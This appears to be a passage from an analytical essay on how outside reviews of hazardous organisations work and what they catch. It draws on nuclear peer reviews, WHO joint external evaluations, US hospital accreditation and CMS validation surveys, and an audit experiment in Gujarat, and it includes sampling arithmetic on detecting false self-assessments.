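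A resolved finding can also come back. Wahlström and colleagues report that the same observations recur in peer reviews. They suggest that findings may be too abstract for staff to connect with their daily work, that they may reflect a dilemma inside the organisation that has no good solution, or that managers may be too busy with operational tasks. A team that returns after 18 months could correctly mark such a problem as resolved and miss its return a year later. WANO and INPO have a better chance of noticing, because WANO repeats its reviews on a four-year cycle and INPO checks earlier corrective actions at later evaluations.

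### How much a sample can catch

No team can test everything in a self-assessment. Suppose that a host makes 50 claims, three of which are false, and that the reviewers check 10 at random. The first false claim has 40 chances in 50 of falling outside the sample. If it does, the second has 39 chances in 49, and the third then has 38 in 48. The probability that the team misses all three is

(40 × 39 × 38) / (50 × 49 × 48) = 0.50.

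The team therefore has a 0.50 probability of checking at least one false claim. If it checks 20 of the 50 claims, the probability of missing all three false ones falls to (30 × 29 × 28) / (50 × 49 × 48), or 0.21, and the probability of checking at least one rises to 0.79. The team would have to check 31 claims to raise that probability to 0.95.

The team is also much more likely to find at least one false claim than to find all three. Its chance of covering all three is less than 1% with 10 checks and about 6% with 20. A team that finds one false claim should therefore be suspicious of the claims it hasn't checked. If it only records the finding and moves on, the other two will probably go undetected.

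These figures assume that a reviewer always recognises a false claim. If she recognises only half of them, the probability that 10 random checks expose at least one is 0.27. Better reviewers can therefore improve detection as much as a larger sample. Someone who has run a maintenance department may see at once that a backlog figure is too low, while a generalist would accept it.

### What targeting adds

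INPO's monitoring lets a team do better than a random sample. Suppose the data lead the reviewers to suspect 20 of the 50 claims, and they choose all 10 of their checks from those. If all three false claims are among the 20, the chance of checking at least one rises from 0.50 to 0.89. If two are, it is 0.76. If only one is, it is 0.50, the same as for a random sample of the whole list. If none are, it is zero.

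Targeting visits well depends on good information. INPO used targeting in 2016, when its data showed a rise in events involving basic operator skills. It sent teams to the sites contributing to the trend, and they completed more than 20 visits in 2017 and 2018, watching operators in training and at work. INPO based its concern about operator skills on events across the industry, so no single host could have steered it.

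If a host country proposes the laboratory that reviewers visit, it will naturally propose a good one, and the visit may be less informative than one to a laboratory chosen at random. Reviewers who choose their targets from the self-assessment alone run a similar risk. A sensible team would use most of its checks to follow up its suspicions and choose a few targets at random.

Wahlström and colleagues distinguish broad reviews, which search for problems, from deep reviews, which start from a known problem and look for its causes and the best solution. They suggest doing the broad review first, then concentrating on the areas with most room for improvement. INPO now does some of the broad search through routine monitoring before reviewers visit the site.

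### What advance notice takes away

OSART hosts first meet to plan about a year before the mission, and a country must request a JEE at least three months ahead. Hosts need some of this time to assemble documents and free the right staff. Some also use it to fix real problems, which helps even if the reviewers never hear of them. But Wahlström and colleagues report that plants sometimes assess themselves beforehand hoping to reduce the number of observations, and plants can do that by correcting problems or by making them harder to see.

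In the sampling example, suppose the host uses the notice to disguise one of its three false claims so well that no reviewer would recognise it as false. The chance that 10 random checks expose at least one false claim falls from 0.50 to 0.36. If the host disguises two, the chance falls to 0.20. If it knows in advance which 10 claims the team will check, it can make sure they are all true, and the chance is zero.

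Knowing which records, shifts and sites reviewers will sample helps a host much more than knowing the date. A plant that expects visitors in May can repaint the corridors and rehearse its crews, but INPO already has the plant's old event reports, and OSART reviewers can ask for more documents once they arrive. Hospital surveyors in the United States don't announce the date either, but that would be difficult for an international team that needs visas, interpreters and three weeks of a plant's time. Such a team could still announce its dates and wait until it arrives to name its sample.

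## What outside checking changes, as measured

A review can be worthwhile for three reasons. It may correct the host's self-assessment, make the host safer, or give outsiders a rating that helps them predict which hosts are likely to fail. A review can do one of these without doing the others. For example, a hospital could improve after a review even if the reviewers' scores don't predict failures, and an accurate rating won't make a host safer if the host ignores it.

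### Correcting the self-assessment

In an early study, *Measuring Global Health Security*, Tsai and Katz (2018) compared external and self-assessed scores for epidemic preparedness. Among the 32 countries with both a JEE and an annual self-report to WHO from the same year, the external scores were consistently 1 to 1.5 points lower on the five-point scale.

The annual questionnaire of the time gave each country a percentage instead of a score from 1 to 5. To compare these percentages with JEE scores, Tsai and Turbat (2020) divided them by 20 in *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations*, a follow-up with more countries. The average self-report for laboratories in 2016 was 83%, or 4.15 after conversion, while the average JEE score was 2.8.

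Dividing by 20 slightly understates the gap, since a country with nothing in place gets a 0 on a scale where evaluators can't go below 1. But part of the gap comes from different scoring rules, which probably overstate it by more. The questionnaire's percentage reflected how many of 256 items a country had, whereas a JEE team awards a level only to a country with all of that level's attributes. A ministry with eight of ten laboratory items could honestly report 80%, equivalent to a 4, and get a 2 from the JEE team because one of the missing items was basic.

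The annual report is also a different document from the self-assessment that a country writes for its visitors. In Cameroon, the visitors lowered only 11 of the 48 scores in that self-assessment. A ministry that expects visitors may rate itself more cautiously than it does in the report it sends WHO every year. If so, much of the correction happens before the visitors arrive.

Tsai and Turbat wanted to know whether governments were exaggerating or reading the questions differently. They reasoned that a free press and an active public would make exaggeration harder, so countries with stronger civil liberties should have smaller gaps between their 2016 self-reports and their JEEs. In the raw figures, the opposite was true. Countries with strong civil liberties made up 30% of those with a large gap but about 6% of those with a small one. After they adjusted for human development (a UN index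 of income, education and life expectancy), civil liberties made no clear difference. More developed countries had about three times the odds of a large gap.

They conclude that experts in developed countries interpret the indicators in their own way. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly. They also say that less free countries tended to overrate themselves, but their regression doesn't support this because its margin of error allows an effect in either direction.

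### Better forms or the prospect of a visit

In 2018, WHO replaced the annual questionnaire with one in which countries chose one of five described levels for each of 24 indicators, much as in the JEE. *Improvement in annual reporting of self-assessments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (Kandel, Chungong and Mahjour, 2019) compared the two years.

| | 2017, old questionnaire | 2018, new form |
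|---|---|---|
| Average self-report | 75% | 53.2% |
| Average JEE score, as a percentage | 56% | 52.6% |
| Correlation between the two | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The gap almost disappeared in a year. All three researchers worked for WHO, which had designed both forms. They think the gap shrank mainly because the new form was more specific and easier to interpret. They also suggest that ministries had learned from external evaluation to agree on their answers before sending them.

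The timing helps a little to separate these explanations. Between 2016 and 2017, when the questionnaire was the same but JEE teams had begun their visits, the average self-reported score across the 13 capacities had already fallen from about 77% to 72% in Tsai and Turbat's figures. Tsai and Turbat suggest that countries may have learned the standard from the evaluations, feared that visitors would expose them, or lost funding and become weaker. The following year, when the new form was introduced, scores fell by about 22 points. The two comparisons cover different sets of countries, so they are only a rough guide, but the new form seems to explain most of the decline and the visits some of it.

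The higher correlation also supports the form as the explanation. If every country had lowered its own scores by the same amount, the gap would have closed but the correlation would have stayed at 0.59. Fear of exposure could also have raised the correlation, but only if the countries that exaggerated most corrected their scores most. A better test would compare countries that expected a visit with countries that did not, before and after 2018. Neither team did this, and it would be hard to do well because countries volunteer for the JEE.

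The two scores may also agree closely because a ministry that has just had an evaluation can copy most of its answers from the evaluators' report. In *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*, Razavi, Collins and colleagues (2021) matched 23 of the new form's 24 indicators to indicators in the JEE. They also found that ten of the matched indicators required less detail than the JEE's, which may make them easier to meet. They add that nobody yet knew how well either score predicted a country's performance in an emergency.

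### What JEE scores predict

Gupta, Kraemer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of results from the Joint External Evaluation*, tested whether the scores were a valid measure of public health capacity. For each of 55 countries, they combined the scores in 19 technical areas into one index. They then compared the countries' ranking on this index with their rankings on six other measures, using a correlation in which 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order.

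| Measure | All 55 countries | 23 African countries |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Deaths before age five | −0.87 | −0.59 |
| Healthy years lost to communicable disease | −0.83 | −0.17 |
| National income per person | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Skilled health workers per person | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Public health spending as a share of the economy | 0.36 | 0.10 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude from the strong correlations in the full sample that the JEE probably measures what it should. But the index follows national income almost as closely as it follows health, and they did not adjust for income. Rich countries have better laboratories and longer lives, so scores based on income alone would have correlated with health nearly as well. Among the African countries, where incomes vary less, only the correlation with child deaths remained statistically significant. A sample of 23 can easily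 miss a moderate relationship, so the African results don't show that the scores are uninformative. The disease figures also date from 2015, before the first JEE, so the study can't show whether the scores predict later outcomes.

*Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* uses pre-pandemic Joint External Evaluation (JEE) scores from 96 countries. The scores were poor predictors of COVID-19 infections and fatality rates, although countries with higher scores had lower mortality from other infectious diseases. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths*, note that people had questioned the JEE because the pandemic hit countries that supposedly had the required capacities.

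COVID-19 was a harsh test of the scores because it killed mainly older people, and high-scoring countries tend to have more of them. Those countries also tend to test more and record deaths more completely, which makes their figures look worse. Governments with similar laboratories chose very different policies, and Razavi and colleagues point out that neither of WHO's scores fully captures political engagement. Even so, a government would have been badly wrong to treat a score of 4 as assurance that it could handle a pandemic.

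Self-reported scores have a similar record. *Learning from COVID-19*, a systematic review, reports that countries with higher self-assessments generally had fewer cases, but that the advantage faded with time and some high scorers had many deaths. *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control* cites research covering 2010 to 2016 in which a 10% higher capacity score was associated with 14% to 20% fewer cross-border disease events. Those scores came almost entirely from the old questionnaire, which external evaluators found too generous. Inflated self-assessments can still rank countries in roughly the right order if most countries inflate them by similar amounts.

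### Accredited hospitals and the rest

Hospitals offer much better data, because thousands of them treat similar patients and a death within 30 days is easy to count. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) covers 4.2 million admissions of Medicare patients aged 65 and over. The Joint Commission or another private body had accredited 3,337 of the 4,400 hospitals, and state agencies reviewed the other 1,063. Lam and colleagues compared hospitals in the same region and adjusted for the patients' illnesses and the hospitals' size, location and teaching status.

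| Outcome | Accredited | State-reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only medical readmissions and patients' ratings differed significantly, and the ratings favoured the state-reviewed hospitals. The difference in medical deaths narrowly missed the strict threshold that Lam and colleagues set because they were testing several outcomes. If that difference is real, it would mean four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. That is a large difference, so their conclusion that accreditation has no association with mortality is a little too firm.

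Every hospital in the study had an outside reviewer, either a private accreditor or a state inspector, so this does not prove that outside review does nothing for patients. PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (2018), a US government summary, suggests that the two kinds of reviewer may have converged in method and effectiveness. The choice among accreditors seems to matter even less. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compares hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by its rival DNV on 24 measures and finds one significant difference, in deaths from heart failure. Chance alone would produce about one such difference in 24 comparisons.

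Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objects that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation sets out to improve, and cites a count in which 135 of 170 published articles favoured accreditation or certification. The objection is fair, but measuring only those outcomes makes it easier for accreditation to look effective. Surveyors check procedures, so a hospital that prepares for them will probably score well on procedures, whether or not more of its patients survive. The count also gives strong and weak studies equal weight, and journals may be more willing to publish favourable results.

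*The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, identifies 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five found no benefit, and none concluded that accreditation did harm overall. The strength of this evidence depends largely on what each study compared. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that deaths from heart attack and stroke in South Korean hospitals fell after accreditation. It compares the same hospitals before and after, so better treatment over the same years could explain some or all of the fall.

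*Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* uses a comparison group and finds no significant gain in effectiveness, efficiency or safety. In-hospital deaths may have risen. Accredited hospitals may have begun to receive sicker patients, which could explain a rise, but deaths also rose among heart attack patients, whose condition is severe to begin with. Mexico's scheme may be worse than others, and results from one country can't settle whether accreditation works. Still, this finding is a reason to give less weight to studies without a comparison group.

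The best evidence for the ratings themselves comes from Denmark. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* reports that patients in Danish public hospitals that complied more fully with the accreditation standards were less likely to die within 30 days, though no less likely to be readmitted. The survey result would therefore be useful to a patient choosing between two hospitals, but this doesn't establish that the survey saved anyone, because a well-run hospital may both satisfy surveyors and keep patients alive.

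### The week of the visit

Differences in outcomes between hospitals may reflect differences that existed to begin with. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) avoided this problem by comparing each hospital with itself. Because the surveys are unannounced, patients admitted in a survey week should resemble those admitted shortly before or after. The study covered 1,984 hospitals surveyed between 2008 and 2012 and compared about 245,000 admissions in survey weeks with 1.46 million in the three weeks on either side.

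Of the patients admitted in survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. To test whether this was chance, Barnett and colleagues assigned the hospitals random survey dates 1,000 times. The drop in deaths was larger with the real dates than with 99.5% of the random ones. In major teaching hospitals, the death rate was 5.93% in survey weeks and 6.41% in other weeks.

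Staff did not seem to save these patients by doing better on the surveyors' checklist, since rates of a common hospital infection and the main patient-safety indicators did not change significantly. In *Under Scrutiny*, Miller reports the researchers' guess that doctors and nurses were more alert because somebody was watching, and adds that the effect faded soon after the surveyors left.

This is the best evidence that a visit can make a host safer. It is also discouraging, because a hospital has a survey week only once every 18 to 36 months, and an improvement limited to that week will hardly affect its annual death rate. Surveyors also see the hospital at its best, even when they arrive unannounced. A reviewer who watches a nuclear control-room crew for two weeks probably has the same problem, and INPO's year-round data are more likely to reflect normal operations.

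### Sending a second team

The most direct way to find out what reviewers miss is to have a second team review the same site. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, did this for decades. In the latest version, state inspectors did full surveys of a sample of accredited hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit, without knowing what the accreditor had found. CMS counted a hospital against the accreditor if the state team cited a serious deficiency and the accreditor had cited nothing comparable. A serious deficiency is one that substantially limits a hospital's ability to give adequate care, or that harms patients' health and safety.

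The newest figures are in CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), and CMS gives the earlier ones on its website.

| Fiscal year | Hospitals surveyed twice | State team found a serious deficiency | Accreditor missed at least one | Share of all hospitals surveyed twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 98 | 50 | 45 | 46% |
| 2017 | 95 | 47 | 43 | 45% |
| 2018 | 107 | 57 | 50 | 47% |
| 2019 | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% |
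| 2020, to 4 March | 40 | 19 | 18 | 45% |

CMS calls the last column the disparity rate. It understates how often accreditors miss serious deficiencies, because it includes hospitals where the state found none. Over the whole period, state teams found serious deficiencies in 221 hospitals, and accreditors missed at least one in 198 of those (90%).

Other features of the count are unfair to accreditors. An accreditor that caught four serious deficiencies out of five gets no credit for the four. At each of five psychiatric hospitals in 2020, some of the Joint Commission's findings matched the state's, yet its disparity rate was 100%. A fault may also have appeared in the weeks between the visits. CMS treats the state team as correct, so the rate doesn't count anything serious that the accreditor found and the state missed. Two competent teams, each seeing part of a large hospital, would disagree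 fairly often. One rule does favor accreditors, because CMS accepts a minor citation by the accreditor as a match for a serious one by the state.

Many of the missed deficiencies concern buildings and fire safety, which CMS describes as historically the main source of citations. Home health agencies, which treat patients at home and have no such requirements, had a disparity rate of only 8% in 2019. But buildings explain only part of the disparity. In the same year, the Joint Commission missed a serious health and safety deficiency in 31% of its hospitals that were surveyed twice, and a serious physical environment deficiency in 23%.

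Even with these allowances, the figures strongly suggest that a hospital that has just passed can still have serious faults. The other regimes have no comparable figures, because nobody sends a second JEE team to a country, or a second INPO team to a plant, two months after the first. Their miss rates could be higher or lower than those of hospital accreditors.

CMS stopped its repeat surveys in March 2020 because of the pandemic. They were still suspended when it published *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), a set of rules that take effect in June 2027. CMS has meanwhile been testing a different method, in which observers accompany the accreditor's surveyors and score their work. Under the new rules, an accreditor with unacceptable scores must submit a correction plan that the public can see (CMS, 2026).

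Direct observation is easier on hospitals, which no longer have two full surveys in two months. It can also show why a surveyor missed something, whereas a repeat survey shows only that it happened. But surveyors who know that someone is scoring them will presumably take more care, as hospital staff do, while the repeat survey measured what accreditors did when they thought nobody was checking. CMS also says that some accreditors had been telling hospitals the survey date in advance, against its policy, and they are unlikely to do that with an observer on the team.

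### Dangers that reviewers missed

Nuclear accidents are too rare for this kind of counting, so the evidence comes from individual cases. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, still contained it.

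The corrosion had probably gone on for years. Staff had photographed rust-coloured deposits on the lid during refuelling in 2000. Filters in the radiation monitors inside the containment building clogged with rust so often that by 2001 workers were changing them every day or two. The NRC had inspectors based at the plant, but it regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer. INPO usually visited about every two years, so at least one of its teams must have been there while the acid was corroding the lid. INPO's reports are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether that team noticed the clogged filters, or whether it asked why they mattered and accepted a poor answer.

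Davis-Besse shows the risk of using a plant's reputation to decide how closely to review it, as INPO now does when it sets the size of the visits it makes every two years.

The failure at Fukushima Daiichi was in the assumed height of a tsunami. The plant's owner, Tepco, had designed its defences for one of 5.7 metres. In 2008 Tepco's staff calculated that a tsunami could reach more than 15 metres, but the company did not give the regulator that figure until 7 March 2011, four days before a wave of about that height arrived. Blandford and May (2012), in *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, conclude that people had anticipated the danger and disregarded it. They also point to an earlier warning, the 1999 flood at the Le Blayais plant in France.

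An IAEA team reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator in 2007, before the accident. It accepted that the regulator was independent in practice from the part of government that promoted nuclear power, but suggested that the law could make this clearer. After the accident, Japan decided to separate the two. Blandford and May welcome the decision, and treat capture of the regulator by the companies it oversees as a problem in several countries.

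A visiting team of operators would have had little chance of catching the tsunami problem, because peer reviewers mostly compare how a plant is run and maintained with practice elsewhere and normally take the approved design as given. A crew at Fukushima could have performed perfectly in a simulator that assumed a dry site. Blandford and May, who admire INPO, similarly say that it deals with lessons about operations and that the industry must learn many others. They also found that after accidents, plants more often adopted changes that made them run more efficiently, such as standard procedures, than changes that cost money at once to prevent an uncertain disaster, such as flood defences. Reviewers drawn from the same industry might well share that preference. The European stress tests included a question to operators about how high the water could rise, but they were held only after Fukushima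 had flooded.

These cases show that a host can satisfy several layers of outside reviewers for years while a fatal weakness grows, and that its own staff may have the decisive evidence. They can't show how often reviewers miss a danger, because they are famous because the danger became visible, and a review that prevents an accident leaves nothing to investigate.

### INPO and four decades of improvement

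INPO attributes four decades of better plant performance to its own work and the industry's support for it. American reactors did improve, from producing less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 to about 90% since the early 2000s. Sudden automatic shutdowns, which most plants had several times a year in 1980, are now rare.

Much else changed over the same period. After Three Mile Island, the NRC imposed new requirements on training, control rooms and emergency procedures, and it later added maintenance rules and a new inspection system. Operators gained better fuel, better instruments and decades of experience with the same machines. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and large companies bought plants from small local utilities. An owner that earns money only when its reactor runs has a strong reason to prevent breakdowns, with or without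 INPO. Several poor performers also closed in the 1990s, which raised the average without improving any plant.

Every American nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no similar American plants outside it for comparison. Comparing the United States with other countries doesn't help much either, because WANO has reviewed plants worldwide since soon after the Chernobyl accident. Researchers studying the chemical industry have had an easier comparison to make, because some companies stayed outside its safety programme.

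Some of the plants that improved after a bad INPO rating would have improved anyway, because a plant that has had an unlucky year will probably have a better one next. INPO started monitoring plants all year because some declined after their evaluations. The same effect could explain part of that decline, since some of those plants may have been ordinary ones that reviewers had seen in a good year.

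A moderate version of INPO's claim is still believable. Its teams bring methods from one plant to another and report weaknesses directly to people who can pay to correct them, which probably has some effect. Blandford and May consider a strong, independent regulator necessary for safety but not sufficient, so INPO could have contributed without being the main cause.

INPO has the data for a better test. It evaluates each plant in 13 areas, so it could compare areas where reviewers recorded a finding with equally weak areas, at the same plant or another, where they recorded none. It could then check whether the areas with findings improve more over the next two years. This comparison would control for new owners, new rules and better technology, which affect a whole plant or the whole industry. Outsiders can't run this test because INPO keeps its findings and ratings private.

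## Who the reviewers are and who pays them

A reviewer can miss a fault, or see it and leave it out of the report. Experience of the work helps her see faults, but whether she reports them depends more on who pays her and whom she can't risk offending. Most reviews of hazardous organisations use peers lent by similar organisations, permanent staff of a review body, outside auditors who work for a fee, or a mix of these.

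### Peers on loan

Wahlström and colleagues point out that a WANO peer reviewer may already have tried the host's solution at her own plant and know its drawbacks. She also remembers incidents there and looks for the same warning signs at the host plant. This experience is especially useful when the host has assessed itself, because the team then has to judge how honest the self-assessment is, and a reviewer who has written one knows the wording people use to avoid detail.

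WANO covers only the reviewer's direct costs, so she has no fee to protect. But if the host's staff might one day review her own plant, she has a reason to go easy on them and hope they will do the same for her, even if nobody proposes it. Wahlström and colleagues warn more generally of teams that take shortcuts in their "willingness to please". They also describe how the team leader rewords blunt statements diplomatically, which helps the host accept a finding but can make it too vague to act on. They give no figures for how often leniency affects a review.

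Defenders of peer review reply that peers are harder to fool. Peers can be both harder to fool and more lenient, so the size of each effect matters. Suppose, using invented figures, that a peer recognises 80% of the faults she comes across and reports three quarters of those, while an outsider recognises 50% and reports them all. The peer then reports 60% of the faults and the outsider 50%. If the peer reports only half of what she recognises, her figure falls to 40%, below the outsider's. A slightly lenient expert could well be more useful than a generalist who reports everything.

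Peer reviewers should be least lenient in a large field. A WANO reviewer comes from one of many plants and may never meet the host's staff again, whereas in a field with three or four hosts the same people would keep reviewing one another. It also helps if a permanent employee of the reviewing organization leads the team, as in the IAEA's OSART reviews, because the leader has no plant that will be reviewed in turn.

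Direct competitors may be tempted to exaggerate a rival's faults or take its secrets. The simplest safeguard is to keep them off the team, though in a small field that may leave nobody qualified. Some American nuclear companies now compete with one another, and INPO expects members not to use INPO information for competitive advantage.

None of this helps with a mistake that the whole field makes. When Wahlström and colleagues studied WANO in 2003, it recruited peers only from other nuclear plants, which helped hosts trust the teams. The researchers suggested occasionally adding safety managers from airlines, chemical plants or health care. An outsider might question assumptions that nuclear peers share, such as the assumption that a coastal reactor will not flood.

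### Permanent staff

Permanent staff see many hosts, so they can tell an unusual weakness from a common one and carry lessons from one review to the next. But people who review for a living gradually lose touch with the work they review, and they can fall into a routine. Wahlström and colleagues consider routine perhaps the largest challenge for a programme that has already completed many reviews. A reviewer who gave a plant a high rating two years ago may also be slow to see evidence that the rating was wrong.

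Regular turnover reduces these problems, but some experience is lost. WANO's staff usually stayed for five years or less, so Wahlström and colleagues urged WANO to record what its staff had learned before they left. At INPO, employees on loan from the industry make up about a third of the technical staff. They know current practice, but most will return to a company that INPO reviews, and they may not want to make enemies there.

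INPO's funding creates a different kind of conflict of interest. According to INPO's chapter in the NRC's national report, members pay dues based on how many sites and reactors they have. INPO's board, made up of its president and chief executives from the member companies, approves the dues each year and elects the president. The companies under review therefore jointly control their reviewer's budget and choose its leader. But no single plant can choose its own review team, and its owner owes the same dues after a bad rating as after a good one.

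This arrangement probably makes INPO more honest about individual plants than about the industry. Most members gain if INPO is strict with the worst plant, but if they all found a standard too expensive, they could weaken it together. INPO's advisory council has 10 to 15 people from outside the industry, including scientists, educators and business executives, but it can only advise. INPO also stays out of public campaigns for nuclear power, because taking part could make it look less objective.

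A review body that also helps hosts fix the problems it finds has another reason to stay on good terms with them. Wahlström and colleagues suggest that WANO could do more to help plants improve, but warn it not to become a consultancy. Research on commercial auditors supports the warning. In *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel review many studies and report that auditors tend to be more lenient when they could sell the host other services.

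### Auditors whom the host pays

A professional auditor has no plant of her own to protect and may have more training than a peer in collecting evidence, but she needs the next contract. Short and Toffel also found more leniency among auditors who had known the host for a long time and among those who faced more competition. Competition can encourage leniency because the host is the customer, and some hosts want an easy audit.

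*Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (Lytton and McAllister, 2014) describes how food companies typically require their suppliers to obtain a safety certificate from an auditor whom the supplier pays. Many suppliers want the cheapest certificate they can get, and an auditor doesn't have to be corrupt to give them one. She can lower her price by checking less.

### The experiment in Gujarat

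The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the pollution regulator in the industrial Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited the plant three times for each audit and measured pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

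The rules already contained some of the usual safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Even so, the regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use. Plants that reported their payments paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). The researchers estimate that a full audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

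The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left 240 under the old one. For two years from 2009, they randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the new system and paid the auditor from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees was enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, so the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat readings received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

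Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors there.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that the colleges put there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

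"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention. Under the old system, the auditors reported only 7% of particle readings as above the limit, while the colleges measured 59% above it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%.

The result can't be due to better auditors joining the new system, because 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once in the second year. The same firm reported fewer readings as within the limit at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid it, so the firms could evidently measure pollution properly all along.

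About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. Some of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the old system, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the difference to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance.

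Duflo and colleagues made all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that each part depends on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, and without repeat readings an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. Auditors reported much more pollution once the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and that the cleaner air and water are worth $7,300. They caution that over time the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors.

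Pollution is unusually easy to check, because a second sample taken soon after the first will usually expose an invented reading. Nobody can check this way whether a plant's managers welcome bad news, and two honest reviewers might disagree about it. The Gujarat design should therefore work best for the parts of a safety review that a second person can repeat, such as counting overdue repairs or rerunning a test.

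### Which auditors report more

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) could separate some of the influences that the Gujarat study combined, although it was not an experiment. It analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. One large company conducted the audits to check whether suppliers followed their customers' rules on matters such as child labour, pay and fire safety. The analysis compared each factory with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between factories. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

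| Circumstance | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member | 2% more |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, although each extra year of experience added less. Postgraduate degrees made no clear difference. *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) draws lessons from the research and recommends rotating auditors and having someone other than the audited organisation pay them.

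The effect of payment looks small beside the results from Gujarat, possibly because the buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. An auditor paid by a supplier still had to satisfy the buyer. If so, the host's power to choose its auditor does more harm than the fee itself. But the two results measure different things. The Gujarat researchers had a second reading to compare with the first, while Short and colleagues had only the number of violations, and a team that reports more violations may just be fussier.

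Rotation can also slow reviews. Managers at auditing firms told Short and colleagues that a returning auditor works faster because she knows the site and the staff. Where a newcomer would need months to understand the host, it may be worth keeping the same auditor and accepting a 4% drop in reported violations. Duflo and colleagues similarly suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better for complex work such as financial auditing. A review body could also keep one member of the previous team and replace the rest.

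Independence is not always an advantage either. Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel (2020), in *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing*, found that auditors employed by a global clothing brand outperformed independent ones. This is one company's experience, but it makes sense, because the brand's reputation suffers if its auditors miss something. A reviewer who works for an interested party can still be reliable if that party wants accurate findings.

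### When overstating pays

Suppose a host gains G by overstating its safety. Reviewers expose the overstatement with probability p, and exposure costs the host L. This loss includes the original gain if the host has to give it back, along with any penalty from regulators, insurers or customers. On average, overstating pays when

G > p × L.

To deter a host that considers only this sum, L must exceed G divided by p. In the earlier sampling example, 10 checks give a p of 0.50, so the loss must be more than twice the gain. With 20 checks, p is 0.79 and the loss must be more than about 1.3 times the gain. If a false claim is worth $10 million to the host, doubling the checks reduces the loss needed to deter the host from $20 million to just under $13 million.

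These figures hold only if the reviewers report what they find. If an auditor who makes 20 checks hides half of what she finds to keep the client, p falls from 0.79 to about 0.40, and the loss must be 2.5 times the gain. An honest auditor who made only 10 checks would deter the host more.

An auditor deciding whether to be honest faces a similar calculation. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues estimate that travel and proper sampling cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per audit, which it could save by inventing the readings. The accuracy payments put at most 17,500 rupees per audit at risk. An auditor who cared only about those two sums would have kept cheating, but most didn't, and reporting had already improved in the first year, before the accuracy payments began. Auditors may have feared losing future work or their certificates, or some may have preferred to do the job properly once somebody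 covered the cost.

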